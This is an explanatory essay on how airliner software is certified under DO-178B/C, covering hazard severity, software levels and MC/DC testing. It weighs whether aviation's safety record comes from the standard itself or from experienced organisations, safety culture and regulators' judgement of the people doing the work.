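# Why Aircraft Software Is Safe: Certification Standards, Stated Safety Goals and the Role of Experience and Safety Culture

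## How software is approved for use on an airliner

Software runs much of a modern airliner, including its flight controls, autopilot, navigation and fuel system. Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, a regulator has to certify the design, including its software. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Both accept software mainly on evidence that its developer met the objectives of one industry document, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, known as DO-178. RTCA, an American nonprofit, writes it jointly with a European counterpart, EUROCAE. The 1992 edition is DO-178B, and the current one, from 2011, is DO-178C.

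The safety record of this software is very good. Rushby (2011) reported in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft have since crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after flight-control software acted as specified on false sensor data. Whether those crashes count depends on how one defines a software error.

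Nobody has shown how much of airliners' safety record is due to DO-178. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway wrote that "little is known" about whether such standards work, or even about what it would mean for one to work. The companies that follow the standard also tend to be careful and experienced, and their care might explain the record just as well. Separating the two would require a comparison fleet of airliners with software built to no standard, which no one has flown or will fly.

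### From a hazard to a requirement

Fuel management shows how approval works. A large airliner carries fuel in several tanks, and software controls the pumps and valves that move it between them. The software has to keep the engines supplied and distribute the fuel's weight so that the aircraft stays balanced and its structure isn't overloaded.

Approval starts with the aircraft as a whole and turns to software late in the process. The manufacturer's engineers list what the aircraft has to do and work out what would happen if each function failed. Two guidelines from SAE International, an engineering standards body, cover this stage. ARP 4761 contains methods for analysing hazards, and ARP 4754A describes how to develop the aircraft and its systems using that analysis.

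A function can fail by stopping, by working incorrectly or by doing something nobody intended, and Rushby points out that the last two are often worse. If automatic fuel transfer stops and a warning light comes on, the pilots may well have time to move the fuel themselves or land early. If the software instead pumps fuel out of the tank that feeds an engine and gives no warning, the first sign of trouble may be the engine stopping.

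The engineers then place each failure condition in one of five severity categories. The FAA's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines a catastrophic condition as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A hazardous condition greatly reduces safety margins, overloads the crew so badly that they may not do their jobs properly, or seriously injures or kills a small number of people other than the crew. A major condition significantly reduces safety margins and may injure someone. A minor condition adds a little to the crew's work or causes some discomfort. The last category is for failures with no effect on safety, such as a dead entertainment screen.

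The category shapes the design, because no single failure may lead to a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is. If one stuck valve could cut off fuel to both engines, the engineers must add another fuel route and analyse that too, because new equipment can fail in new ways. They repeat this process for the aircraft, then its systems, then the parts of each system.

The engineers who analyse the aircraft's safety treat the program in the fuel computer as a single component, write down what it must do, and give those requirements to a software team. After that, the program is checked against the requirements, and the safety analysis stays with the engineers.

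Testing alone can be enough for simple equipment, but a complex system has too many possible states to test. For complex systems, the FAA therefore accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors. The standard for this work in software is DO-178.

### From a requirement to evidence

For example, engineers may decide that the difference in fuel between the two wings must stay under some limit. The software team turns this into high-level requirements, such as opening the cross-feed valve and running the pump on the heavier side when the difference passes a set amount. It then writes low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, followed by the code and tests.

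*Verification of Safety-critical Software*, by Andersen and Romanski, whose firm, Verocel, verifies avionics software, describes the process. Reviewers check whether each requirement is accurate, consistent and possible to verify. Each item, from requirements to code and test results, must link to the one above it, so that an inspector can trace a requirement such as a wing-imbalance limit to specific lines of code and test results. An item with no parent may be an unintended function, so it goes back for a safety assessment.

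Testers derive tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests exercise. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there. The most critical software must meet a strict criterion called MC/DC, which covers each condition in each program decision. Developers are not allowed to trust even their compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, unless they have verified it as thoroughly as flight software.

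The developer writes plans for development, verification, quality assurance and version control, along with an overall plan to agree on with the regulator. Auditors check that the teams follow these plans. The FAA certifies complete aircraft and engines, not the fuel software by itself, because, as Rushby explains, many hazards have come from unexpected interactions between systems that looked separate.

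### One in a billion

The American rule behind the safety analysis, section 25.1309 of the federal regulations, requires worse outcomes to be rarer. Catastrophic conditions must be "extremely improbable", meaning that none is expected to occur in the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type. FAA and EASA guidance quantifies this as an average probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

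In a derivation, Rushby assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Each aircraft has 10 systems, and each system has 10 ways to fail catastrophically.

- 100 aircraft × 3,000 hours × 33 years ≈ 10 million flight hours
- 10 systems × 10 conditions = 100 catastrophic conditions
- 1 ÷ (10 million hours × 100 conditions) = 1 in a billion, per condition, per hour

At that rate, each condition has about a 1 percent chance of occurring during the fleet's lifetime, so about one occurrence would be expected across all hundred conditions. "Not expected to occur" is therefore true of each condition separately, but barely true, if at all, of the whole set.

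The limit of one in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic system failure goes back to the British authority that certified Concorde. In the 1960s it estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, which left one in ten million hours for systems. Analysing every hazard to show that the total stayed below this figure proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share, or one in a billion. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982.

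Neither derivation fits a modern fleet. Manufacturers now build thousands of some aircraft types, and 5,000 aircraft on the same schedule would fly about 500 million hours. If the design had a hundred failure conditions exactly at the limit, the fleet would suffer about fifty catastrophes. Airlines lose far fewer aircraft of any one type to system failures, so real designs must do better than the limit or have far fewer such conditions.

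The FAA describes the numbers as aids to engineering judgement, not as goals for the accident rate. It has kept them unchanged since Concorde because the safety achieved in service has been acceptable. The good safety record is therefore at least as much a reason for keeping the numbers as a result of them.

### Software levels

The severity category also determines the software level, a grade from A to E that sets how many DO-178 objectives the developer has to meet. If a fault in the fuel software could be catastrophic, the software is Level A.

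| Worst failure condition | Permitted probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) | Software level | DO-178B objectives | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 66 | 71 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 65 | 69 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 57 | 62 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 28 | 26 |
| No safety effect | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

Some objectives also call for independence, meaning that someone other than the author does the checking. DO-178C requires this for 30 objectives at Level A, 18 at Level B, 5 at Level C and 2 at Level D.

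The higher objective counts in DO-178C overstate how much stricter it is than DO-178B. Some of the added objectives were already implied in the older text. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, a guide to the changes, explains that the revisers thought DO-178B already struck the right balance between effort and confidence, and set out to update it "without raising the bar". They based that view on two decades of use, since they had no measurement of what each objective contributed.

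The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) still allows a company with established DO-178B processes to use them for new software. The processes must have no known deficiencies, and the company must already have used them on a certified product at the same or a higher level.

### What kind of standard this is

Airliner software is approved through standards-based certification, in which the developer follows an agreed standard and produces the evidence it requires. The standard, DO-178, is objectives-based, meaning it sets out what the developer must achieve and leaves the method open. Critics often mistakenly call it prescriptive, a term for standards that specify methods.

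Graydon and Holloway trace this mistaken label to the large number of requirements in such standards and to the way their writers frame them, around a model development process. But developers have latitude in how they work. DO-178B contains no rule on how to run a review, for instance. Some firms hold a meeting at which everyone signs, while Verocel makes one engineer solely responsible for each item. The order of work isn't fixed either. Developers can even reconstruct missing requirements from existing code, though this practice worried the FAA enough that it commissioned a study. Andersen and Romanski remark that a valid system for tracing requirements to code could be little more than a stack of index cards.

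A developer can also depart from the text of DO-178B, which permits alternative methods of meeting an objective. Using DO-178 is itself voluntary. The FAA recognises it as an acceptable means of compliance, but not the only one. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European counterpart of the FAA's guidance, allows an applicant to propose another means if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety.

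In practice, replacing a method is difficult. A developer must show that the substitute serves the intent of the objective, and Rushby notes that DO-178B left most of those intents unstated. A companion volume to DO-178C now gives a rationale for each objective. Its writers meant to finish it early enough to settle arguments over the main text, but according to Pothon it came too late for that. Almost all developers take the standard route, and *Making the Implicit Explicit*, by Holloway, describes DO-178B as the primary path to approval of airliner software for about two decades.

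The rival approach is outcome-based certification, in which the regulator judges the finished system against a stated safety goal. The term is used in two senses. In the first, testers run the system, count the failures and compare the rate with the target. Nuclear plants do something close to this for the software that protects a reactor, using extensive random testing to support a claim of less than one failure in a thousand demands. In the second, the developer writes a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that this particular system is acceptably safe for its intended use. A safety case can include a measured failure rate, but it does not have to.

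Airliner certification combines the two approaches. Regulators judge the aircraft and its systems against stated safety goals, including the one-in-a-billion figure, and the software inside them against a standard.

### Who checks the work

The FAA delegates findings of compliance to authorised people outside the agency and does not assign its own engineers to every software project. For software, the main delegate is the designated engineering representative (DER). The FAA approves DERs, but most of those Rushby describes are employees of the companies whose work they examine, and others are outside consultants. DERs follow a project from start to finish and hold reviews at fixed stages.

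Letting an applicant's own employees do some of the regulator's checking looks like a conflict of interest, as Rushby concedes. The argument for it is that an insider knows the system better than a visiting inspector could, and that it makes far more people available to do the work. European authorities have done more of the checking themselves and charged applicants for it.

At large manufacturers, the FAA delegates to whole units as well as to individuals. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, it authorises a unit inside the company, whose members make findings for the agency while remaining on the company's payroll. Boeing has one.

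The FAA's 2017 circular also covers projects in which the agency chooses not to take part in the liaison between developer and regulator that DO-178C requires. The applicant can then count the liaison objectives as met once it has produced the required documents. It still has to submit a few of these and provide anything else on request.

As of 2026, the rules for assessing an airliner's systems are newer than the guidance for its software. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a change to the regulations, standardised the criteria for analysing hazards across those systems. The accompanying guidance is intended partly for the agency's designees, so delegation remains part of the framework. DO-178C is still the current edition of the software standard, and the FAA lists its 2017 software circular as active.

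### Rates and correctness

The safety targets for the aircraft are failure rates per flight hour, but the evidence required for software concerns correctness, meaning whether the program does what its requirements state. The permitted failure rate is a hundred times lower at Level A than at Level B. Level A adds one objective to those for Level B in DO-178B and two in DO-178C, which also requires independent checks on a dozen more objectives at Level A than at Level B. Nobody has shown that these additions make software a hundred times less likely to fail, or less likely by any particular factor.

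The FAA classes a mistake in requirements, design or code as an error, which may cause a failure but does not count as one. Its probability figures apply only to hazards that engineers can control statistically, such as a pump or a sensor breaking down. It assigns software a level instead of a probability. This works as a classification, but a program that shuts the wrong valve can stop an engine just as a broken pump can. A faulty program will also repeat its mistake whenever the same circumstances recur, and they recur at some rate, whether or not anyone can calculate it.

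Fuel software that satisfies every requirement can also be unsafe, because it can still starve an engine if one of those requirements is wrong. In *Explicate '78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) set out step by step the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit, and concluded that this argument depends on a separate safety process and on sound system requirements. The software team relies on engineers earlier in the development process for both.

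Rushby calls the mismatch a conundrum and asks how more evidence of correctness can give assurance of a lower failure rate. By 2011 the question had received what Rushby calls "scant attention".

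## The case that the standard itself makes the software safe

Defenders of DO-178 point first to its safety record. When Daniels and Tudor wrote *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022), DO-178B was almost 30 years old and about 27,000 commercial jets were in service. They point out that nobody had ascribed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to software that was built to the standard and failed to meet its requirements. They conclude that meeting the standard's objectives has been enough. Holloway calls the evidence of its success "quite strong" and adds that software has helped to reduce accidents. Ground-proximity warning systems, which use software to alert crews who are about to fly into terrain, have nearly ended a kind of accident that, according to Rushby, once caused half of all deaths in aviation.

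On this view, the standard works because it preserves what the industry has learned. Investigators look for the causes of every accident and incident, and their findings inform later standards. Anyone interested can help write those standards, and by law the meetings are open to the public. A firm writing its first flight software can therefore avoid mistakes that others have made. Rushby describes the result as a solid "floor", meaning that a system that follows the standard is very likely to be adequately safe.

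The standard may also affect who builds the software and how hard they try. A Level A project has to meet 71 objectives and produce documents to prove it, which a firm without skilled engineers would struggle to do. Since an airline can't fly passengers in an uncertified aircraft, a regulator who doubts a design can insist on a better one. Graydon and Holloway heard versions of both arguments at a workshop they organised in 2014 on whether such standards work.

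### How the objectives work together

No single objective would catch every mistake, so the case depends on how they combine. Suppose the system engineers set the permitted fuel imbalance between the wings in kilograms, and the software team copies the number but assumes it is in pounds. Testing won't reveal the error, because testers take their expected results from the software team's requirement. A reviewer who compares that requirement with the engineers' original can catch it. DO-178C calls for this review at every level from D up. At Levels A and B, someone other than the author must do it, which helps because an author who misread a requirement may well misread it again.

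Testers must write their tests from the requirements, not from the code. Engineers from NASA, the FAA, Boeing and the avionics maker Rockwell Collins explain why in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001). Someone who works out the expected result by reading the program will tend to accept whatever the program does, and cannot notice a function that the programmer left out.

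Tests written from requirements can also show that a program does what it should, but not that it does nothing else. Programmers can meet the same requirement in different ways. In an example from Hayhurst and colleagues, software has to monitor a stop light. One programmer reads the red lamp's signal directly, and another infers red whenever green and yellow are both off. The two programs agree until all three lamps fail, and a tester who sees only the requirement doesn't know which program is in use.

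The team therefore measures how much of the code the tests exercised and must account for anything they missed. If the team needs another test to cover the missed code, it must derive that test from a requirement too.

This evidence is of little use unless it refers to the program that actually flies. Configuration control, which means labelling and tracking every version of the documents and code, connects the two. Holloway and Graydon describe what would go wrong without it. Inspectors couldn't tell which version of the code a test result belonged to. Engineers could report a problem and then lose track of it. The team might be unable to rebuild an old version of the program exactly, because a newer compiler can produce slightly different machine code. All the configuration objectives apply from Level D upward, though not to every document.

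### MC/DC step by step

DO-178 has three main criteria for measuring how thoroughly tests exercise the code's logic, and each level from C up adds one. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At Level A, they must also satisfy MC/DC, which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

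Suppose the fuel software should open the cross-feed valve if the valve is healthy (A) and either the imbalance is over the limit (B) or the pilots have ordered a transfer (C). The decision is "A and (B or C)". Each of the three conditions can be true or false, so testing every combination would take eight tests, while MC/DC needs four.

| Test | A: valve healthy | B: imbalance over limit | C: pilots' order | Correct result |
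|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Open |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Stay shut |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Stay shut |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Open |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A but give different results, so A affects the result by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C.

Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy decision coverage, since the valve opens in one and stays shut in the other. But a faulty program that checked only whether the valve was healthy, and ignored the fuel and the pilots, would pass both tests. It would fail test 3, because it would open the valve when the valve should stay shut.

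The four tests can still miss a mistake. If the programmer wrote "B or C, but not both" instead of "B or C", the program would pass all four, because none makes both B and C true. The valve would stay shut if the pilots ordered a transfer while the imbalance was over the limit, which is just when they might order one. Hayhurst and colleagues note that only a test with both conditions true can distinguish the two kinds of "or".

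MC/DC doesn't ensure that the numbers in the code are correct either. If software should react to any altitude above 2,500, tests at 25 and 32,000 satisfy MC/DC, but a program with its threshold at 10,000 would also pass them. Good testers would catch the error by trying 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501. Coverage shows only which parts of the logic the tests reached, so the choice of test values still matters.

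MC/DC is attractive because the number of tests it requires grows slowly. A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. With 36 conditions, that is 37 tests against about 69 billion, which would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second. Such decisions are rare. Hayhurst and colleagues report that, of 20,256 logical expressions in Level A software from five pieces of airborne equipment, two had 36 or more conditions and 81 percent had only one, for which MC/DC requires nothing beyond decision coverage. Even so, Hayhurst and Veerhusen reported in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that many developers in an industry survey thought the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

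Rushby argues that the objective serves three purposes, the most obvious being thorough testing. The objective also forces developers to write detailed requirements. Because the tests must be based on the requirements yet exercise every condition in the code, the requirements need essentially the same branches as the code. If the fuel requirements mentioned the imbalance limit but not the pilots' order, no test based on them would show C changing the outcome. The team would have to add the missing requirement or remove C.

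The remaining purpose of measuring coverage is to expose unreachable code. A programmer might carry over code from an older aircraft that no requirement on the new one could ever trigger. The coverage measurement would show that no test had reached it. Such code is a hazard because it sometimes turns out to be reachable in circumstances that nobody foresaw.

RTCA's explanation of coverage measurement, which Hayhurst and colleagues quote, mentions thorough testing and unintended functions but not detailed requirements. A developer could therefore propose a substitute for MC/DC that served every published purpose but lost the benefit of detailed requirements. Rushby warns that a substitute aimed only at thorough testing might make DO-178B less effective.

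### The argument that DO-178C leaves unstated

These mechanisms show how the objectives catch mistakes, but DO-178C doesn't explain why meeting all of the objectives should make software safe enough to fly. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the missing argument for the FAA as an assurance case, which is a safety case broadened to cover properties besides safety. They stayed close to the standard's text and its supporting documents and avoided guessing at reasons. Several outsiders reviewed the work, including the FAA's former chief scientist for software.

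The reconstruction separates a main argument, about whether the software does what it should, from a confidence argument, about whether the evidence justifies believing that it does. Test coverage belongs in the confidence argument, because a program can be correct even if nobody has tested every line.

At Level D, the main argument has two premises: that the high-level software requirements faithfully develop the system requirements, and that the finished program faithfully carries out those high-level requirements. Both are needed because a program could satisfy its requirements and still fail if they misstated what the system needed. The further premises of the confidence argument are that the team planned its work, measured its tests against the requirements, controlled its versions, ran quality assurance and kept the regulator informed.

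Level C keeps the same main argument, but the high-level requirements must also be verifiable, follow the project's written standards and contain accurate algorithms. The larger change is that the team must also check the low-level requirements, software architecture and source code. Holloway and Graydon first put the low-level requirements in the main argument, then moved them to the confidence argument, and several DO-178C experts agreed with the move. On this reading, a Level D program could be just as correct as a Level C one, but there would be less reason to believe it was correct.

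Level B adds three objectives on compatibility with the aircraft's computer, three on whether the low-level requirements, architecture and source code can be verified, and one on decision coverage. It also requires independence for a dozen checks that Level C already includes. At Level A, which covers the most critical software, the main argument contains nothing new and reuses the Level B conclusion. Everything Level A adds to Level B, including MC/DC, serves to increase confidence.

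In an earlier, preliminary sorting of the 71 Level A objectives, Holloway assigned 21 to the main argument and 36 to the confidence argument, and treated the other 14 as context, such as the objective to define the project's activities. This partly answers Rushby's question of how more evidence of correctness can support a lower failure rate. A higher level mostly gives stronger grounds for believing that the program is correct, though the reconstruction can't show how much stronger.

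The argument gets from correctness to safety by assuming that the system requirements include everything needed for safety, so software that meets them is safe. Holloway and Graydon accept this reasoning for airborne software, and think some critics of DO-178C have missed it because it is so well hidden in the text. But the conclusion then depends on a separate safety process that the standard doesn't govern.

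If the engineers who run that process mistakenly assign Level D to software that could cause a catastrophe, the software team can follow the standard and still meet only 26 objectives instead of 71. Holloway and Graydon also doubt that the two processes can stay separate as software takes over more of an aircraft's functions.

Some of the argument's unsupported assumptions are in the standard itself. DO-178C calls for complete documents, but no objective directly requires anyone to show that the software requirements are complete. The standard also usually doesn't explain why a particular set of objectives is sufficient. In many places, Holloway and Graydon found no reason given, so they could write only that meeting the listed objectives is enough.

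The committee behind DO-178C had tried to write a comprehensive rationale. Its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed little on the specific reasons, and least of all on why an objective belonged at one level and not another. The standard may well reflect the industry's lessons, but that claim is weaker because the people who revised it couldn't agree on what many of those lessons were.

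Holloway and Graydon judged the main arguments generally adequate in the abstract, but found that the supporting arguments can be judged only for a real project whose documents are available. They saw this as a reason to think the FAA is wise to approve software only for specific products. It also means that the quality of the argument depends partly on who examines those documents.

### What it would mean for the standard to work

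Standards rarely state their aims in a testable form, so Graydon and Holloway set out four definitions of what it might mean for a standard to work.

The most ambitious definition is that following the standard reduces uncertainty about how the software will behave, or how safe it is, and limits the uncertainty that remains. The objectives then act as filters, each of which may catch faults that others miss, and the regulator judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Graydon and Holloway considered this definition the most relevant to deciding whether a system should enter service, but they thought too little was known to claim that any standard meets it or fails it.

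A narrower definition is that the standard makes developers less likely to commit certain known mistakes, or more likely to catch them. This fits the idea of stored lessons, and researchers could test it by counting how often a mistake occurs before and after a new rule. But lessons can go out of date. A ban on most backward jumps might have prevented errors in assembly language, the low-level code that programmers once wrote by hand, but it doesn't apply to most modern languages.

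A standard could also work by making developers more competent. Engineers may learn good practice while trying to comply, and firms that lack the skill may never enter the business. Several people at the workshop thought that the best teams would go on building acceptably safe software without the standard. If they are right, the standard makes software safer through its effect on other teams.

Under the last definition, a standard is a tool that certifiers can use to refuse approval, or to grant it only if the developer adopts a safer design. The standard could then work even if its wording were vague and some of its objectives ineffective, provided the assessors could recognise an unsafe system.

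The credit goes to different things under these definitions. If the filters work, or the rules prevent known mistakes, most of the credit belongs to the standard's text. If the benefit comes from certifiers' leverage, a regulator could keep every objective and still lose the benefit by losing its experienced assessors. The claim that the standard itself makes software safe is therefore strongest under the definitions that concern its contents, and those are the ones that need evidence about particular objectives.

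Graydon and Holloway add that any judgement must cover cost and the range of systems the standard applies to. DO-178C sets its levels by the harm a failure could do to the aircraft and the people on board. That suits an airliner better than a drone, where the greater danger may be a collision with an aircraft carrying people.

### From a good record to a good standard

Graydon and Holloway find the argument from the safety record unconvincing. Compliant software may be safe because of something else, such as its developers' care and attention. Nobody has measured the link between compliance and safety, and doing so would be hard because the relevant accidents are very rare and different systems may have followed different editions of the standard. Anecdotes about lenient assessors also suggest that "built to DO-178B" has meant different things on different projects. Even if the link is real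 for older systems, it might not hold for more complex and more closely connected ones.

The success of ground-proximity warnings shows that software can prevent accidents, but the benefit comes from what the system does. That success is not evidence that the same system would have been less safe if its makers had followed a different standard.

A comparison between software levels would be more informative, because the standard demands much more at Level A than at Level D. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Daniels (2014) found no public evidence of the defect rate at Level A, any difference between the levels, or what any single objective achieves. Daniels, then an engineer at Verocel, proposed an experiment on existing open-source software, such as the encryption library OpenSSL. One team would verify the software to Level D while another worked up through Levels C, B and A, and the researchers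 would compare the faults found with the effort spent. Few experiments have measured what individual objectives contribute.

Defenders can point to the kind of failure rather than the number. In most of the incidents that Daniels drew on, the software did exactly what its requirements specified, but those requirements were unsafe in some circumstance that nobody had foreseen. Implementation faults, where the program departs from its requirements, seem to have caused very few incidents. Rushby likewise found that essentially all failures of flight software came from improper requirements.

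That is the pattern one would expect if DO-178 worked, since its main job is to ensure that software meets its requirements. It also makes a general explanation such as careful developers less convincing. The same careful industry produces both the requirements and the code, so care alone does not clearly explain why the requirements go wrong so much more often.

The comparison has weaknesses, though. Requirements may be harder to get right than code under any standard. Code that correctly implements a wrong requirement also passes every test derived from that requirement, so the error is more likely to remain when the software enters service. Graydon and Holloway cite evidence that requirements are the bigger problem in safety-critical software generally. If the same pattern appears outside aviation, DO-178 can't be its main cause.

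Some requirements faults may also fall within the standard's scope. DO-178 requires evidence that the software requirements comply with the system requirements, and Rushby suspects the process is vulnerable at this step.

Daniels and Tudor also reject the idea that a standard must provide a measured failure rate. DO-178C states that a software level doesn't imply one, and they argue that the usual statistical models exaggerate what an error-free run can prove. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without error and fail on 29 February 2020. Littlewood and Strigini disputed the paper in the same journal, in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*.

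The example is awkward for the defence of DO-178, which also relies on a long record without a certain kind of failure. That record is stronger evidence than the record of any one program because it covers many different ones, but it is still limited to past aircraft in past conditions.

Another argument for the standard rests on caution and doesn't depend on proof that the standard works. People who want to cut costs say that some DO-178B objectives are unnecessary. Daniels replies that if nobody knows why the standard has worked so well, the industry could stop doing something that matters and find out through an accident. For example, a team that saw MC/DC only as a way to measure tests could replace it and end up with vaguer requirements. This caution is a good reason to keep the objectives, and equally to preserve conditions that no objective mentions, such as the long experience and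 safety culture of the firms that build the software.

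## The case that experienced, safety-minded organisations do the work

Few companies build airliner software, and most of them have done so for a long time. Rushby suspects that part of the safety record is due to how these companies work, not to anything in DO-178B. The slides for his talk *Scientific Certification* (Rushby, 2007) begin the argument with a fuel emergency.

In February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost engine power, and the crew found that fuel was critically low. They declared an emergency and landed at Amsterdam. The aircraft had two fuel-management computers, which compared their condition so that the healthier one could send its output to the rest of the aircraft over a shared data bus. On this flight both computers had faults, and one could not send anything over the bus, but the system rated that one healthier and put it in charge. Further backups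 would take over only if both computers had failed, and the computers' output indicated that they had not.

In the 2011 paper, Rushby called flaws like this one "egregious" and wondered how they could have passed DO-178B. Perhaps the standard alone is a weaker guarantee than the record implies, and other factors have helped keep the software safe. Rushby suggests these may include the companies' long experience and safety culture, the industry's conservatism, and close monitoring of suppliers by integrators such as Boeing and Airbus.

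Rushby had put this more strongly in 2007, writing that current practice "may be insufficient in the absence of safety culture". By 2011 Rushby was more cautious, arguing that the standard probably works because its contents are sound and companies apply them diligently, but "perhaps" also because of factors outside it. Rushby also allowed that DO-178B might be strong in some areas and weak in others. Outsiders can't easily tell, because companies don't publish their internal data and little becomes public until an incident leads to a report.

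The A340 emergency shows that software can pass DO-178B with a serious flaw, but Airbus, an experienced integrator, had also accepted that fuel system. The case for crediting experienced organisations therefore also needs an explanation of how their habits prevent other flaws, and evidence that they do.

If Rushby is right, Daniels's warning about dropping something that matters applies more strongly to habits than to objectives. A developer who wants to skip a DO-178 objective has to justify it to the regulator, but an engineer who knew why a requirement was worded as it was can retire without any such review, and no document would record the lost knowledge.

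Rushby's suspicion fits the opinion, voiced at the 2014 workshop, that the best teams would build acceptably safe software without any standard. Graydon and Holloway reported that opinion without endorsing it, and nobody has tested it. Those teams also learned their trade in an industry that already had standards, and might not have become so good without them, even if they no longer needed them.

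Graydon and Holloway describe a study that could detect such influences. Researchers would count the defects in a representative sample of DO-178C projects. If a factor the standard never mentions, such as whether programmers work in offices or cubicles, had a large effect, defect counts would differ between projects in ways the standard could not explain. The obstacle is that companies would have to release their defect records.

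### How experience could make software safer

Rushby expects companies with a long history of safety work to embrace the practice behind a standard, while others might follow only the "letter of the law". One reviewer of the fuel software's requirements might confirm that each matches a system requirement and sign the form, while another might ask what happens if the computer in charge can't send commands. Both reviews produce the same signed form, so an auditor can't tell from it which one took place.

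A company's priorities affect the kind of review it gets. Daniels points out that Microsoft is right, as a business, not to minimise defects, because removing more of them could delay a product and lose customers to a competitor. A company with those priorities could still comply with DO-178, but it would have a commercial reason to do no more than the standard requires.

Integrators can catch problems that no single supplier would see, because the makers of the fuel computer and the engines each know their own product but not necessarily the other's. According to Rushby, Boeing and Airbus have worked closely enough with their suppliers to reduce the danger that a hazard involving two systems is missed. Outsourcing may weaken this protection.

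Safety also depends on people volunteering what they know. If a programmer sees an odd result that never recurs and doesn't report it, no reviewer will hear of it. Researchers at Berkeley found that people were unusually willing to report in what they called high-reliability organisations, meaning organisations that could have failed catastrophically many times but did not. *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience* (Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods, 2022) describes this work, which began with American air traffic control, electricity grids and the navy's nuclear aircraft carriers. Those organisations rewarded people who reported errors instead of blaming them. Rushby worries that some countries are now undermining this openness in aviation by treating accidents as crimes.

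The Berkeley researchers also found that managers in these organisations resisted new technology. The resulting mix of old and new equipment let people keep working without electricity and kept their manual skills in practice. A familiar design appeals to an aircraft maker because earlier projects have already exposed many of its faults. American air traffic control stayed essentially the same for some 30 years, which helped its safety record but left it struggling to handle more flights.

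Pilots are another protection outside the software standard. When a sensor unit failed on a Boeing 777 near Perth in 2005, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels concludes that aviation may have relied less on automation than people supposed. If so, some faults that got through certification did no harm only because a skilled crew dealt with them. Daniels also sees growing evidence that crews are becoming less able to cope when automation fails.

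Much of what experienced engineers contribute is tacit knowledge, or know-how they use but have not written down. A tester who has seen fuel sensors misread when an aircraft banks will try those readings, even if no requirement mentions banking. DO-178 can require tests derived from requirements, but it cannot list every value an experienced tester would try.

### Regulators who judge the people

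Tacit knowledge also makes the regulator's job harder, because an inspector who lacks it can't easily tell whether the engineers have done their work well. Downer (2009) argues in *Watching the Watchmaker* that the FAA gets around this by assessing the people who build aircraft instead of the aircraft.

Downer starts with a test that looks simple, which checks whether a jet engine can survive hitting birds. Engineers run the engine at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. FAA rules require the birds to strike where the engine is most vulnerable, but that point depends on the design of the blades and on the mass and speed of the bird. The FAA chose a speed of 200 knots, arguing that a faster bird can stress the blades less. The pilots' union doubted that this was proven. Even for this one test of one component, specialists from several fields had to settle such questions by judgement.

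Software is even harder for an outsider to judge. In 1989 an internal FAA review found that the agency had delegated nearly all the certification work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system, a computer that plans and guides the flight, because its own staff did not know the system well enough. In the FAA branches responsible for advanced computer systems, the manufacturers' designees handled an estimated 75 to 95 percent of test plans. Across the agency, the number of designees per FAA certification employee rose from about three in 1980 to eleven in 1992. The government's auditors concluded in 1993 that designees were doing between 90 and 95 percent of all regulatory activities.

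In Downer's account, the FAA is left with "second-order" regulation, which means deciding whose judgement to trust. Its designees typically have 15 to 20 years' experience, and through them it hears what engineers think of one another, including who is careful and who only talks well. Downer cites a British defence regulator who had met teams "you wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine" (a slot machine) in the same organisation as teams fit for safety-critical work. In 1998 the National Research Council, which advises the American government, recommended that the FAA focus more on the competence and integrity of design organisations and less on finding problems in particular designs.

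This gives DO-178's paperwork a second use. Downer quotes Rushby's earlier remark that, since nobody can measure "how well we've done", assessors look at "how hard we tried". A regulator can learn something about a company from poor evidence for its 71 objectives, however much or little each objective contributes to the software. If Downer is right, the standard and the organisation are not really rival explanations, because the standard is one way the regulator finds out what kind of organisation it is dealing with.

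The usual argument for trusting insiders is that aircraft makers want safe aircraft as much as the regulator does, and Downer finds it credible. After a string of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, passengers lost confidence in the DC-10, airlines cancelled their options to buy it, and its maker, McDonnell Douglas, eventually had to merge with Boeing. But if self-interest were enough, certification would be unnecessary. A maker that risks its survival on a new model also has reasons to tolerate more risk, and an engineer who helped to build a system is not its most impartial judge.

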